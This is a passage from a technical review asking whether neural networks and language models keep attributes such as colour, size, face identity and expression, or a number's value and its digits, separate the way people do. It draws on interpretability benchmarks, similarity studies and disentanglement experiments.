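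With more attributes, researchers can hold out particular combinations. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses eight conditions, four on each side of the distinction being tested. It trains the readout on three conditions from each side, then tests whether the readout correctly classifies the remaining two.

The result also depends on where researchers measure. Yang and colleagues removed the activation function from one block of the language model Gemma 4 E2B, just before the layer they read. They tested 18 concepts, each a translation between two languages. The directions became more consistent for all 18, and readouts transferred at least as well as before for 17, with an average gain of about one percentage point. Removing the function may help researchers find a better direction, but the scores come from an altered network.

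Even a readout that transfers perfectly may rely on information that the network never uses. Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Classical View*, trained one network to recognize people's faces and another to recognize expressions. Each network's representations could then be used to label both identity and expression in a new set of photographs. The network trained on identity therefore keeps information about expression, but this does not show whether a smile changes which person it identifies.

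### Changing one attribute inside the model

Intervening on a representation tests whether the model uses it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for this, *RAVEL*, from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. To test whether they have isolated a city's continent, for example, the researchers run a language model on a sentence about Tokyo, copy the part of its representation that seems to encode the continent, and put that part into the model's representation of Paris. If they have isolated the continent, the model should place Paris in Asia but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

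Three scores summarize the result for an attribute *A*:

- Cause(*A*) is the share of questions about *A* for which the answer changes to the value copied from the other entity.
- Iso(*A*) is the share of questions about the other attributes for which the answer stays correct, averaged over those attributes.
- Disentangle(*A*) = ½ [Cause(*A*) + Iso(*A*)]

By these definitions, an intervention that changed nothing would score about 50%, with a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1. Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama2-7B. The best one searched for directions that changed the intended answers and preserved the rest. It scored 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new prompts, so it separated the attributes only partly. A method based on probes, which search for directions from which an attribute can be read, scored 48.8% and 50.9%.

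A failure to separate two attributes may come from the method rather than the model. When the researchers trained a method only to change the continent, its interventions also changed the time zone 62% of the time. This happened much less often when they trained the method to preserve the other attributes. But country and language remained linked under all five methods trained with labelled data, as did latitude and longitude. This is stronger evidence that the model entangles them, although every method worked on the representation at a single word position. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses the questions about country, continent and language, finds that these attributes can generally be separated.

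Some spillover between attributes may be sensible inference. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of making a model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the city's language. A model that changed the language to Japanese might be inferring it from the country, even if it represented country and language separately.

Testing for fused attributes requires measuring the model's behaviour, because the angle between two directions doesn't reliably show whether changing one attribute will affect the other. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used different prompts to find directions for the same behaviour in Llama2-7B. The cosines between these directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet their average effects on the model were similar, so even nearly perpendicular directions can affect the same behaviour. Overlapping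 directions may also leave each other's attributes unchanged if later layers correct for the overlap. Adding a direction made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the test questions, so a small average spillover between attributes could hide large effects that cancel out.

### Ratings of independently varied attributes

Researchers can also test a model without access to its internals by asking it to rate replies on each attribute. In an orthogonal design, they combine every level of one attribute with every level of the other. For honesty and politeness, they might write four replies about each of many subjects: a polite truth, a rude truth, a polite falsehood and a rude falsehood. Honesty and politeness are then uncorrelated in the replies, so any correlation between the ratings must come from the model, provided that the four replies about each subject differ only in honesty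 and politeness.

Let *a* be a reply's honesty and *b* its politeness, each with a variance of 1. Suppose that some of each attribute leaks into the rating of the other:

honesty rating = *a* + *kb*, politeness rating = *b* + *ka*

The correlation between the ratings is then 2*k*/(1 + *k*²). A modest leak of *k* = 0.2 produces a correlation of 0.38.

A correlation of zero does not rule out fusion. If politeness raises honesty ratings and honesty lowers politeness ratings by the same amount, the effects cancel in the correlation. Researchers should report how much each attribute affects each rating. A correlation can also appear when neither attribute affects the other's rating, for example if a model rates replies about certain subjects higher on everything. If researchers ask for both ratings in one conversation, the model may also base its second answer on its first.

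The wording of the question also matters. If researchers ask how "good" a reply is, a model that counts both honesty and politeness may have understood the question differently from them. In the experiments with irrelevant text, adding a passage changed 4.3% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers on one benchmark. When the prompt introduced the same passages as captions "possibly related to the image", 42.0% of answers changed. Some of that difference may be a reasonable response to a misleading prompt. Defining each attribute and trying several wordings would help researchers tell fused attributes from ambiguous questions.

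### Similarity judgements

The contrast between city-block and Euclidean distance provides another test. Suppose a model judges that two objects differ by 1 when only their size differs, and also by 1 when only their brightness differs. If both differ by the same amounts, city-block distance predicts a judgement of 2 and Euclidean distance predicts 1.41. More generally, if the judged difference is *D*, the exponent in the distance formula is

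*r* = log 2 / log *D*

A judgement of 1.5, for example, gives an exponent of about 1.7. This holds only if the model's ratings are proportional to distance, which researchers would need to check with other pairs.

The judgements have to come from the model's behaviour, such as its ratings or confusions. If researchers instead measure the straight-line distance between internal representations, their choice of measure may determine the result. When a network represents two attributes along perpendicular directions, this distance is √(*x*² + *y*²), so the exponent is 2 even if the network can use each attribute on its own.

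Networks can behave like people when they generalize. In *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*, Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) trained a network on pictures of clearly visible and camouflaged animals. When they chose suitable prototypes, generalization fell steadily with distance. But they did not compare the two distance rules, so the result does not show whether the network fused any attributes.

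### Counterparts in general recognition theory

General recognition theory distinguishes a change in how an attribute appears from a change in the rule for answering. To apply it to a model, for example to test whether size and brightness are fused, researchers need many versions of each item, such as different photographs or wordings, so that the model's readings form a distribution.

| Test on a model | Counterpart in the theory |
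|---|---|
| Filtering cost, or accuracy compared across brightness levels | Perceptual and decisional separability together |
| Distribution of size readings at each brightness | Perceptual separability |
| Cross-condition generalization | Part of perceptual separability: whether the same direction and cut-off work |
| Correlation between size and brightness readings for versions of one item | Perceptual independence |
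| Answers compared across brightness levels when size readings are equal | Decisional separability |
| Effect of brightness on average size ratings | Perceptual and decisional separability together |
| RAVEL interventions | None, since the theory does not describe internal changes |
| Exponent fitted to similarity judgements | None directly |

Researchers can record both a model's size reading and the answer that follows it. In principle, this lets them tell whether brightness changes the reading or only the answer, which they cannot do for people with Garner's filtering task. But this works only if the model bases its answer on the reading, which researchers would need to confirm with an intervention.

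### A Garner experiment for models

A literature search found no published experiment that gives Garner's filtering task to a modern vision or language model. The closest studies use the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the colour the word spells. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Psychophysics*, tested 108 vision-language models on this task and on tasks with distracting letters or numbers around a target. The models were more accurate when the irrelevant information agreed with the correct answer than when it conflicted.

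*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in 47 models, using a larger benchmark of 4,410 tasks. Larger models generally resolved the conflicts better, but in the hardest conflicts they fell below chance while smaller models stayed at chance. People show a similar dip when they have little time to respond, so the researchers treat a model's size as a stand-in for processing time.

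These experiments compare cases where two attributes agree with cases where they conflict, whereas Garner's compares cases where an attribute is fixed with cases where it varies. In the Stroop task, the word and the ink color each suggest an answer, so a model could represent them separately and still give the wrong answer. Brightness does not suggest an answer to a question about size, so interference between them would need another explanation.

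A direct test could use the simple figures from Lee and colleagues' experiments. A program draws the figures, so researchers could show identical images to people and models. The model would receive labelled examples in its prompt, then a new image to classify. In the baseline condition, all the images would have the same brightness. In the filtering condition, brightness would vary among the examples independently of size. Other sets would have brightness increase with size or decrease with it. The prompt would always name the attribute to judge, because correlated examples alone would not show which one it was.

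Each new image would appear after both baseline and filtering examples, so any difference in the answer would have to come from the examples. The main measure would be the average drop in the margin for the correct answer:

Margin cost = *m* in baseline − *m* in filtering

Here *m* is the log probability of the correct answer minus the log probability of the wrong one. Researchers would also report accuracy, and would need to make the images hard enough that the model makes some errors.

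Several controls from the human research would apply. The two attributes should be about equally hard to judge alone, because Wang, Fu and colleagues found that difficulty could determine whether faces produced interference. Niv and colleagues' Roving Baseline condition could help separate the effect of variation from the effect of extra information. Every prompt should contain the same number of examples, because long inputs can themselves cause problems. Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reports that the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on the Stroop task collapsed as the word lists grew longer.

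The experiment would also need at least two pairs of attributes, one that people fuse, such as saturation and brightness, and one that they separate, such as colour and size. If varying saturation lowered a model's margins for brightness, but varying colour did not lower its margins for size, the model would show the same pattern as people. If margins fell equally for both pairs, the more likely explanation would be that varied examples make any task harder for the model.

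## Do models fuse the same perceptual and numerical attributes as people?

Until someone gives models Garner's filtering task, the evidence must come from other tests. Researchers have asked models how similar things are, trained readouts on the models' representations, and given networks the category problems that psychologists designed for people. Models represent many of the attributes people use, but few of these tests show whether a model can use one attribute while ignoring another. The clearest results concern numbers. A number's digits affect some language models' choices even when only its value matters.

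### Similarity between rocks

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, compared models with people on 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological types. They asked vision-language models, which accept both images and text, to rate the similarity of all 64,620 possible pairs from 1 to 9. A scaling program then placed the rocks in an eight-dimensional space, where rocks that a model rated less similar were further apart. An earlier study had built a similar space from people's similarity ratings, and seven of that space's dimensions matched attributes that people had also rated directly, such as lightness and grain size.

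Sanders and colleagues also tested image networks that cannot give ratings, so they used the straight-line distance between a network's representations of two rocks instead. The networks included a CLIP encoder, which learns to match images with captions, and ResNet-50, which learns to classify images. The table gives the correlation between each model's dimension and the human one.

| Attribute | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4o | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
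|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Grain size | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Roughness | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Shininess | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Organization | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Colourfulness | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Red-green hue | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

The models differed most on hue. But when the researchers gave GPT-4o's space ten dimensions instead of eight, its correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80. Two extra dimensions of noise would not raise a correlation across 360 rocks nearly that much, so GPT-4o's ratings did reflect hue, though probably too weakly for it to appear as one of only eight dimensions.

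A correlation of 0.93 for lightness shows that the model's ratings contain information about lightness, but not that the model treats lightness as a special axis or could judge it while ignoring grain size. Before comparing the two spaces, the researchers rotated the model's space to fit the human one as closely as possible. Some rotation was necessary because the scaling program determines only the distances between rocks, which rotation doesn't change. But rotation can produce the human axes even if the model doesn't treat them as special. Suppose a model's ratings depend on the straight-line distance between rocks in lightness and grain size. The program might return one dimension for lightness plus grain size and another for lightness minus grain size. Rotating the space by 45 degrees would then recover both attributes exactly, and both correlations would be 1.

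The ratings themselves could say more if researchers compared how well city-block and Euclidean distance fit them for each pair of attributes.

Rotation can also fail to separate attributes that a network keeps apart. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, to report either the motion or the colour of a display, depending on a cue. Rotating the space did not separate the two attributes at all, but a linear map did when its directions did not have to be at right angles.

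Sanders and colleagues also used the rock spaces to predict how people had sorted 120 of the rocks into ten categories. They put each space into the generalized context model, which classifies an object by its similarity to remembered examples. GPT-4o's space explained 89.5% of the variation in people's responses, compared with 83.5% for the space built from people's similarity ratings. Most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, and the researchers suggest that GPT-4o's ratings were less noisy.

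However, this version of the generalized context model used straight-line distance and weighted all eight dimensions equally. Rotating the space would not change its predictions, so its success is evidence that the distances match, not that the axes do. The two can differ. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's dimensions had the highest average correlation with the human ones, but its space explained only 75.7% of the variation in people's responses. One possible reason is that correlations don't measure how much weight a model gives each attribute.

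### Colour

People usually fuse hue, saturation and brightness. Networks trained to recognize colours can organize these attributes in different ways and still do the task well. In *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) trained networks on computer-generated scenes of an object floating in a room. The networks had to identify which of 1,600 standard colour chips matched the object's surface under varying room light. The chips come from the Munsell system, which describes each colour by its hue, lightness and colourfulness.

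All the networks recognized colours well under changing light. The simplest, with three convolutional layers and two further layers before its output, represented colours along the three dimensions of human colour vision. Larger ResNet-type networks arranged colours in a more complex way. Flachot and colleagues conclude that humanlike dimensions may help a network with this task but are not necessary for it.

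Analysing the simplest network's representations does not test whether it can use one attribute alone, so the network may not fuse colour attributes as people do, even with humanlike axes.

*Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* comes closer to testing separation. The researchers found that an object-recognition network divides the range of hues into categories. But the hues also differed in luminance, or the amount of light, so the network might have relied on both. When they repeated the experiment with luminance varying in the background and in added distractors, the network still formed categories, with borders in similar but not identical places. It could evidently tell hues apart without relying on luminance, but the researchers do not call its representation of colour completely independent of luminance.

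Most other tests of colour in models concern names and categories. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) reviews several and finds that none captures the structure, fuzzy edges and overlaps of colour categories together. Even a test that did might not show whether a model can judge saturation while brightness varies.

### Identity and expression in faces

In people, interference between a face's identity and its expression seems to depend on how hard the judgement is and how familiar the face is. The studies of networks instead test whether a network trained on one attribute also represents the other.

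Schwartz and colleagues trained readouts on photographs from two viewpoints and tested them on a third. For comparison, they used a network trained on pictures of land and a readout that worked directly from the pixels. Each of their face networks carried information about both attributes.

| Readout from | Identity correct (70 people) | Expression correct (7 expressions) |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on identity | 53.8% | 44.4% |
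| Network trained on expression | 20.2% | 53.4% |
| Network trained on land | 29.6% | 33.0% |
| Pixels | 6.3% | 20.4% |
| Guessing | 1.4% | 14.3% |

In both face networks, accuracy on the untrained attribute was highest in the last layers tested. The directions that distinguished people also became closer to perpendicular to those that distinguished expressions. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that working out which parts of an image are due to identity helps a network work out which are due to expression. But the network trained on images of land identified people better than the one trained on expressions did, so some of the information may come from features useful for images in general.

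Tazi, Berger and Freiwald (2023), in *Emergence of Interpretable Functional Specialization in Neural Networks*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion. Their networks trained on one attribute did poorly on the other, and a network trained on both did at least as well as each specialist. The joint network relied on a narrow vertical strip from the upper eye to the mouth for expression, and on a larger area that included the shape of the face for identity. The results conflict less than the conclusions do, because each specialist in the work by Schwartz and colleagues was also better at its own task, and the gap for identity was large.

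Dahl, Rasch and colleagues (2016), in *Integration or separation in the processing of facial properties*, used a linear method instead of a deep network. They found the directions that best distinguished individual people, then used only those directions to classify other attributes. Accuracy was 96% for sex and 96% for race, about as high as with directions chosen for those purposes. For expression, it was only 36%, compared with 78% for directions chosen to distinguish expressions. The difference is partly to be expected, because a person's sex and race were the same in every photograph of them, so directions that tell people apart can also separate these groups, whereas a person's expression changes between photographs.

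None of these experiments measured interference. Schwartz and colleagues held out a viewpoint, so their readouts were trained on every expression. An experiment closer to the human ones would train a readout to recognize people from neutral faces alone and test it on smiling ones.

### The value of a number and its digits

A written number has a value and a string of digits. The number 200 is closer in value to 199 than to 100, but its digits match those of 100 in two places and those of 199 in none. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models keep these two attributes separate. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-8B, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999.

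The researchers tried to explain the ratings with two measures of distance. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one string of digits into the other, so it is 1 for 100 and 200, and 3 for 199 and 200. The other measure reflects the finding that people represent large numbers less precisely than small ones. Apart from a tiny correction that allows for zero, the corresponding similarity is

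*s*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−|log *x* − log *y*|)

This is Shepard's exponential law applied to a logarithmic scale, so the similarity of two numbers is the smaller divided by the larger. It is 0.5 for 100 and 200, and 0.995 for 199 and 200.

The researchers also wrapped each number in *int()* or *str()*, which mark a value in code as a whole number or as text. The table gives the share of variation in the ratings that each measure explained, averaged over the six models. The last column is the difference between the first two.

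| Prompt | Both measures | Value alone | Spelling alone | Added by spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 72.6% | 60.8% | 21.4% | 11.8 points |
| Marked as a whole number | 72.2% | 64.6% | 15.7% | 7.6 points |
| Marked as text | 62.1% | 41.1% | 31.0% | 21.0 points |

Context therefore changed how much value and spelling each mattered, but even when the prompt marked the numbers as whole numbers, spelling explained some variation that value did not. Spelling mattered more in unfamiliar notation. For Llama-3.1-70B, value alone explained 78% of the variation with ordinary numbers, and spelling alone explained 11%. With numbers written in base 4, value alone explained 34% and spelling alone explained 37%.

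A similarity rating is weak evidence of fusion because the question doesn't specify which kind of similarity to rate. A person comparing 100 with 200 might also notice the shared digits. Marjieh and colleagues compared the models with a formula from psychology, not with people's answers to the same question.

Their decision task is less ambiguous. The prompt describes someone who needs a compound at about 785 parts per million and has two test tubes, one at 685 and the other at 791. The second is closer, but the first shares more digits with 785. The researchers made thousands of such problems with three-digit and five-digit numbers and counted how often each model chose the wrong tube.

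| Model | Errors, three digits | Errors, five digits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9% | 47.0% |

Spelling alone had explained 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's similarity ratings, compared with 43% for value, yet the model almost never chose a tube based on spelling. Llama-3.1-70B's ratings had followed value much more closely, but it made hundreds of times as many errors as GPT-4o with three-digit numbers. So a model can mix two attributes when it judges overall similarity and still separate them when a task requires only one. People do something similar with size and colour, which both affect how alike two objects seem. The test-tube errors are therefore better evidence than the ratings that the two Llama models fuse value with spelling. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and none wrote out its reasoning before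 choosing, so newer models may do better.

Marjieh and colleagues also looked inside Llama-3.1-8B by training one readout to recover the numerical distance between two numbers and another to recover the edit distance. The first readout's answers correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance, but also at 0.39 with edit distance. The second's correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with numerical distance. Numbers close in value often share digits, so even perfect readouts would show some overlap, and we can't tell from these correlations how much of the overlap comes from the model.

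Other work finds that language models represent numerical value very precisely. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested readouts based on the assumption that a model encodes a number as a set of waves of different lengths. For example, 13 and 23 have the same position on a wave that repeats every ten, but different positions on a longer wave. The researchers trained the readouts on numbers in ordinary sentences and tested them on numbers not seen in training. In six models, the readouts recovered the exact number more than 90% of the time in most layers.

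A model may represent a number's value accurately and still make the errors in the test-tube task, because the digits may also influence its choice. The waves might explain part of the apparent effect of spelling. If a model uses a wave that repeats every ten, its representations of numbers with the same last digit will be partly alike, whether or not it compares the numbers as text.

### Numbers in embedding models

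Embedding models have less opportunity to correct such a mixture because they turn each text into a single vector, and search software compares these vectors directly to find texts with similar meanings. Opitz and Michail tested 24 embedding models on phrases such as "5 meters" and "8 kilograms" in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (September 2026). Two popular models placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, presumably because 2.5 and 7.5 look more alike.

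For each pair of phrases, the researchers then checked whether the one nearer in quantity to a reference phrase also had the vector more similar to that of the reference. The models were right 68% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best reached 75%. Bigger models were not clearly better. The three sizes of Qwen3 embedding model, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all scored between 68% and 70%.

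Opitz and Michail traced much of the problem to spelling. They tested 24 models on 100 random numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. In 19 of the models, shared characters or word fragments predicted the similarity of the numbers' vectors better than numerical closeness did. In the most extreme case, Google's EmbeddingGemma, vector similarity had a rank correlation of 0.52 with similarity in spelling and 0.03 with numerical closeness.

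The vectors might still contain the quantities in a form that the standard similarity measure misses. To test this, the researchers trained a linear readout that could give more weight to useful coordinates, but it raised the average rank correlation with true distance only from 0.33 to 0.36. They conclude that the problem is not just a badly calibrated similarity measure. However, their readout used the absolute difference between two vectors on each coordinate, which may not recover distance if the vectors encode numbers as waves. Štefánik and colleagues found that the form of a readout matters a lot for numbers, though they studied language models, not embedding models. Either way, software that relies on the standard measure will often treat numbers that look alike as close in value.

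### Human category problems

Models can also be compared with people on the six category types of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, since people tend to find Type II easier than Types III to V only when they can separate the attributes.

Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, built networks that start with a human-like preference for simple rules. They took 10,000 concepts from an existing model of human learning that favours short logical rules, such as "green or triangle". They then used meta-learning, which meant training a network on a small learning task for each concept to find starting weights that let it learn a new concept from a few examples.

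The six types ranked in roughly the same order of difficulty for the resulting network as for people, except that Type II was harder than Type III when the researchers trained it to expect about 12% or 27% of the labels to be wrong. In another well-known experiment, people learned to classify nine objects that varied on four attributes, and then classified all 16 possible objects. The network's answers explained 95% of the variation in people's answers, while those of an ordinary network with random starting weights explained none.

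That comparison provides little evidence about how ordinary networks generalize, because the ordinary network gave every object a 52% chance of being in category A. It had not yet learned anything from the few examples it saw. With more training, it might have learned the categories and generalized them in its own way.

The case where the human-like network failed is more revealing. Each object again had four attributes, each coded as 0 or 1. Objects belonged to category A if their third and fourth attributes matched. The first two attributes were less reliable clues, since each was 1 in three of the four examples of A and one of the four examples of B. By the end of training, people and the network agreed almost perfectly on these eight examples, but they disagreed about which category was more likely for every one of the eight remaining objects. The table shows four of these eight remaining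 objects.

| New object | Category by the rule | People choosing A | Network's probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | A | 66% | 14% |
| 0011 | A | 64% | 32% |
| 1110 | B | 36% | 66% |
| 1101 | B | 36% | 79% |

People tended to answer by whether the last two attributes matched. For these four objects, the network's answers fit the first two attributes better, even though it had classified every training example correctly. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that the network had seen too few rules of this kind during meta-learning, because the model of human learning assigns low probability to long rules. A preference for certain attributes can therefore have no visible effect on the training examples but reverse the answers on new ones.

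Another approach derives the preferences from everyday problems. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent about 10,000 category-learning problems, such as deciding whether a food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein. They trained a network on these problems and compared it with people on several tasks, including the six category types. They report that such networks capture human behaviour across 15 experiments on categories, numerical relationships and decisions, and predict individual choices better than several established models.

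Only a few attributes mattered in most of the invented problems, which could teach a network to look for a few relevant attributes and ignore the rest, much as REFRESH learns its axes from the shapes of natural categories. But Jagadish and colleagues adjusted how random the network's responses were to match people's errors on the six types, so a match in the overall number of errors is weaker evidence than a match in which types are harder.

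Both groups also gave their networks each attribute as a separate input. The networks never had to separate shape from colour in a picture, so even a perfect match with people would not show that the networks could do this. Neither group used the colour patches for which people find Type II harder than Type IV. Researchers could test a vision-language model on the six types twice, once with shapes that vary in colour and size and once with patches that vary in hue, saturation and brightness. If Type II became relatively harder with the patches, as it does for people, the model would probably be fusing the attributes of colour.

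### Comparison by attributes

The table shows these results beside the human evidence. "Not compared" means the model studies included no matching test of whether people fuse the attributes.

| Attributes | People | Models | Test used on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, saturation and brightness | Integral | Unknown; the simplest colour network has humanlike axes and ResNets do not | Analysis of representations |
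| Hue and luminance | Integral | Largely separate in an object-recognition network | Category borders while luminance varies |
| Lightness and grain size of rocks | Not compared | Both present; fusion unknown | Similarity ratings, after rotation |
| Identity and expression of faces | Depends on difficulty and familiarity | Both readable, increasingly along separate directions; interference unknown | Readouts |
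| Value and spelling of numbers, in language models | Not compared | Mixed in similarity ratings; almost separate in GPT-4o's choices, but not in those of Llama-3.1-8B | Similarity ratings and test-tube choices |
| Value and spelling of numbers, in embedding models | Not compared | Mixed | Similarity of vectors |
| Shape, colour and size | Mostly separable | Separate from the start, because each attribute has its own input | Six category types |

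## Does separating attributes help a model handle new combinations?

If a model trained only on red cubes and blue balls represents colour and shape separately, it should be able to recognize a blue cube. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) explains that blue and cube each have a positive probability in the training data, but their combination has a probability of zero. The blue cube is therefore off-distribution for a model that entangles the two attributes, while a model that separates them only has to recognize blue and cube, both of which it saw in training.

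The hope that separating attributes would help models handle new combinations motivated much of the research on disentangled representations, in which each attribute has its own unit. A factorized representation only has to be a sum of one part per attribute, and the parts may share units. In experiments since 2021, some models that were highly disentangled on their training data still failed on new combinations.

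### Finding attributes without labels

Researchers first tried to learn disentangled representations from unlabelled pictures. Many used a variational autoencoder, or VAE, which consists of two networks. An encoder compresses a picture into a few numbers, and a decoder redraws the picture from them. For each unit *j*, the encoder produces an average *μⱼ* and a spread *σⱼ*, and the decoder receives a random number from the corresponding bell curve. In 2017 Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE, which minimizes

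loss = reconstruction error + *β* Σ ½(*μⱼ*² + *σⱼ*² − ln *σⱼ*² − 1)

where the sum runs over the units. A unit that ignores the picture has *μⱼ* = 0 and *σⱼ* = 1, and adds nothing to the loss. A unit that carries information adds more. An ordinary VAE has *β* = 1, and a higher *β* makes information more expensive, which discourages the network from storing the same thing in several units. This often produced units that each followed one attribute, though usually with less accurate pictures.

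*On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of disentanglement, and they also use several scores. Some scores change one attribute at a time and check which units respond. Another, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, starts by predicting each attribute from all the units and recording how important each unit is. If *pₖ* is attribute *k*'s share of a unit's total importance, and there are *K* attributes, the unit scores

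1 + Σ *pₖ* log_*K* *pₖ*

where the sum runs over the attributes. A unit used only for size scores 1. With two attributes, a unit that matters 90% for size and 10% for brightness scores 0.53, and one that matters equally for both scores 0. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to more important units.

In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data cannot guarantee disentanglement without assumptions about the model and the data. Suppose size *s* and brightness *b* are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. The mixtures (*s* + *b*)/√2 and (*s* − *b*)/√2 are then independent and follow the same curve. A decoder that receives the mixtures can undo the mixing and draw the same pictures with the same frequencies, so nobody can tell from the pictures which pair is size and brightness. The argument extends to other independent continuous attributes, because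 a function can reshape each one into a bell curve before mixing and reverse the reshaping afterwards. A method that finds the right attributes must therefore rely on something besides the pictures, such as the design of the network.

Extra information, such as pairs of pictures that differ only in size, can remove the ambiguity. A change in size changes one unit in the disentangled code but both units in the mixed one. Several later methods used pairs like these.

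### Leaving combinations out

Early results looked promising. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) describes a model that redrew handwritten digits with combinations of attributes it had not been trained on, such as a thick 7. But the study did not test whether a more entangled model would have done as well.

*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) compared models with different degrees of disentanglement on two sets of computer-generated pictures. dSprites contains white squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in size, angle and position. 3D Shapes shows an object in a room, and varies the object's shape, size and colour, the colours of the floor and wall, and the viewing angle. The models were ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs with *β* at 8 or 12, and a related type called FactorVAE. Each model had to redraw pictures of a kind left out of its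 training.

| Test | Left out of dSprites | Share of pictures left out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | Ellipses in one corner, within one range of sizes and angles | About 0.4% | All models succeeded |
| Recombination to range | Squares on the right-hand side | About 17% | All models failed |
| Extrapolation | All shapes on the right-hand side | About 50% | All models failed |

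How disentangled a model was made no difference to which tests it passed. In the first test, the missing pictures closely resembled many training pictures, so a model could succeed by relying on overall similarity. In the second, the more entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had been trained to draw there. When Montero and colleagues removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true attributes directly, it still failed to draw squares on the right, so perfect separation at the input was not enough.

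That result left open whether an encoder would represent the new pictures correctly. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, tested this with models that typically scored above 0.95 on disentanglement. To get such high scores, they trained the models to combine two pictures, for example by taking the shape from one and everything else from the other. They left squares on the right, or pill-shaped objects in blue and purple, out of the training data. When the models drew these missing combinations, they usually got the position or colour right but the shape wrong. The encoders also misplaced the new pictures, putting them in regions that belonged to familiar combinations.

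A model can get a high disentanglement score on familiar combinations and still fail to separate the same attributes in a new one. The score may be high because, for example, one unit follows shape and another follows position throughout the training data. But the encoder computes both units from the same pixels, so if the training data had no squares on the right, the encoder may represent one as an ellipse.

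### Reading attributes instead of drawing them

Drawing a picture is harder than naming its attributes. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested whether models could report the attributes of new pictures. They trained more than 2,000 models using 17 methods. Besides dSprites and 3D Shapes, they used faces generated by a neural network and MPI3D, which contains photographs of objects on a robot arm.

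They trained each model on about 30% of the pictures and tested it on the rest. They split the pictures in four ways, one random and three systematic. To test new combinations on MPI3D, for example, they trained on pictures in which the arm was in the lowest six of 40 positions on at least one of two axes. Every position on each axis appeared in training, but most pairs of positions did not. To test interpolation, they left out values between the trained ones, and to test extrapolation, they left out values at one end of the range.

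The table compares an ordinary convolutional network trained on labels from the start with a β-VAE followed by a readout trained on labels. A score of 100% is perfect, and 0% is no better than always guessing the average.

| Pictures | Model | Random split | New combinations | Values in between | Values beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | β-VAE | 99.9 | 99.6 | 90.8 | 34.4 |
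| 3D Shapes | Ordinary network | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 48.9 |
| dSprites | β-VAE | 78.2 | 0.1 | 64.0 | 18.3 |
| dSprites | Ordinary network | 82.3 | 33.1 | 83.1 | 57.7 |
| MPI3D | β-VAE | 79.4 | −6.2 | 10.9 | −9.9 |
| MPI3D | Ordinary network | 99.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |

The β-VAE did no better than the ordinary network in any of these tests, and much worse in some. Among the methods designed to disentangle, however, higher disentanglement scores correlated with better performance (a correlation of 0.63). So disentanglement may help, but learning directly from labels helped more.

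The near-perfect scores for new combinations on 3D Shapes seem to conflict with the failures Montero and colleagues found on the same pictures. One difference is that Montero and colleagues held out combinations of shape and colour, while Schott and colleagues never held out combinations based on shape. Schott and colleagues also point out that the floor, wall and object are in roughly the same places in every picture. A network can detect the wall's colour in one spot and the floor's colour in another, so a new pairing doesn't affect either. Shape and position are much harder to treat separately because they jointly determine which pixels are white. *Lost in Latent Space* similarly concludes that success depends on how attributes combine to produce the picture.

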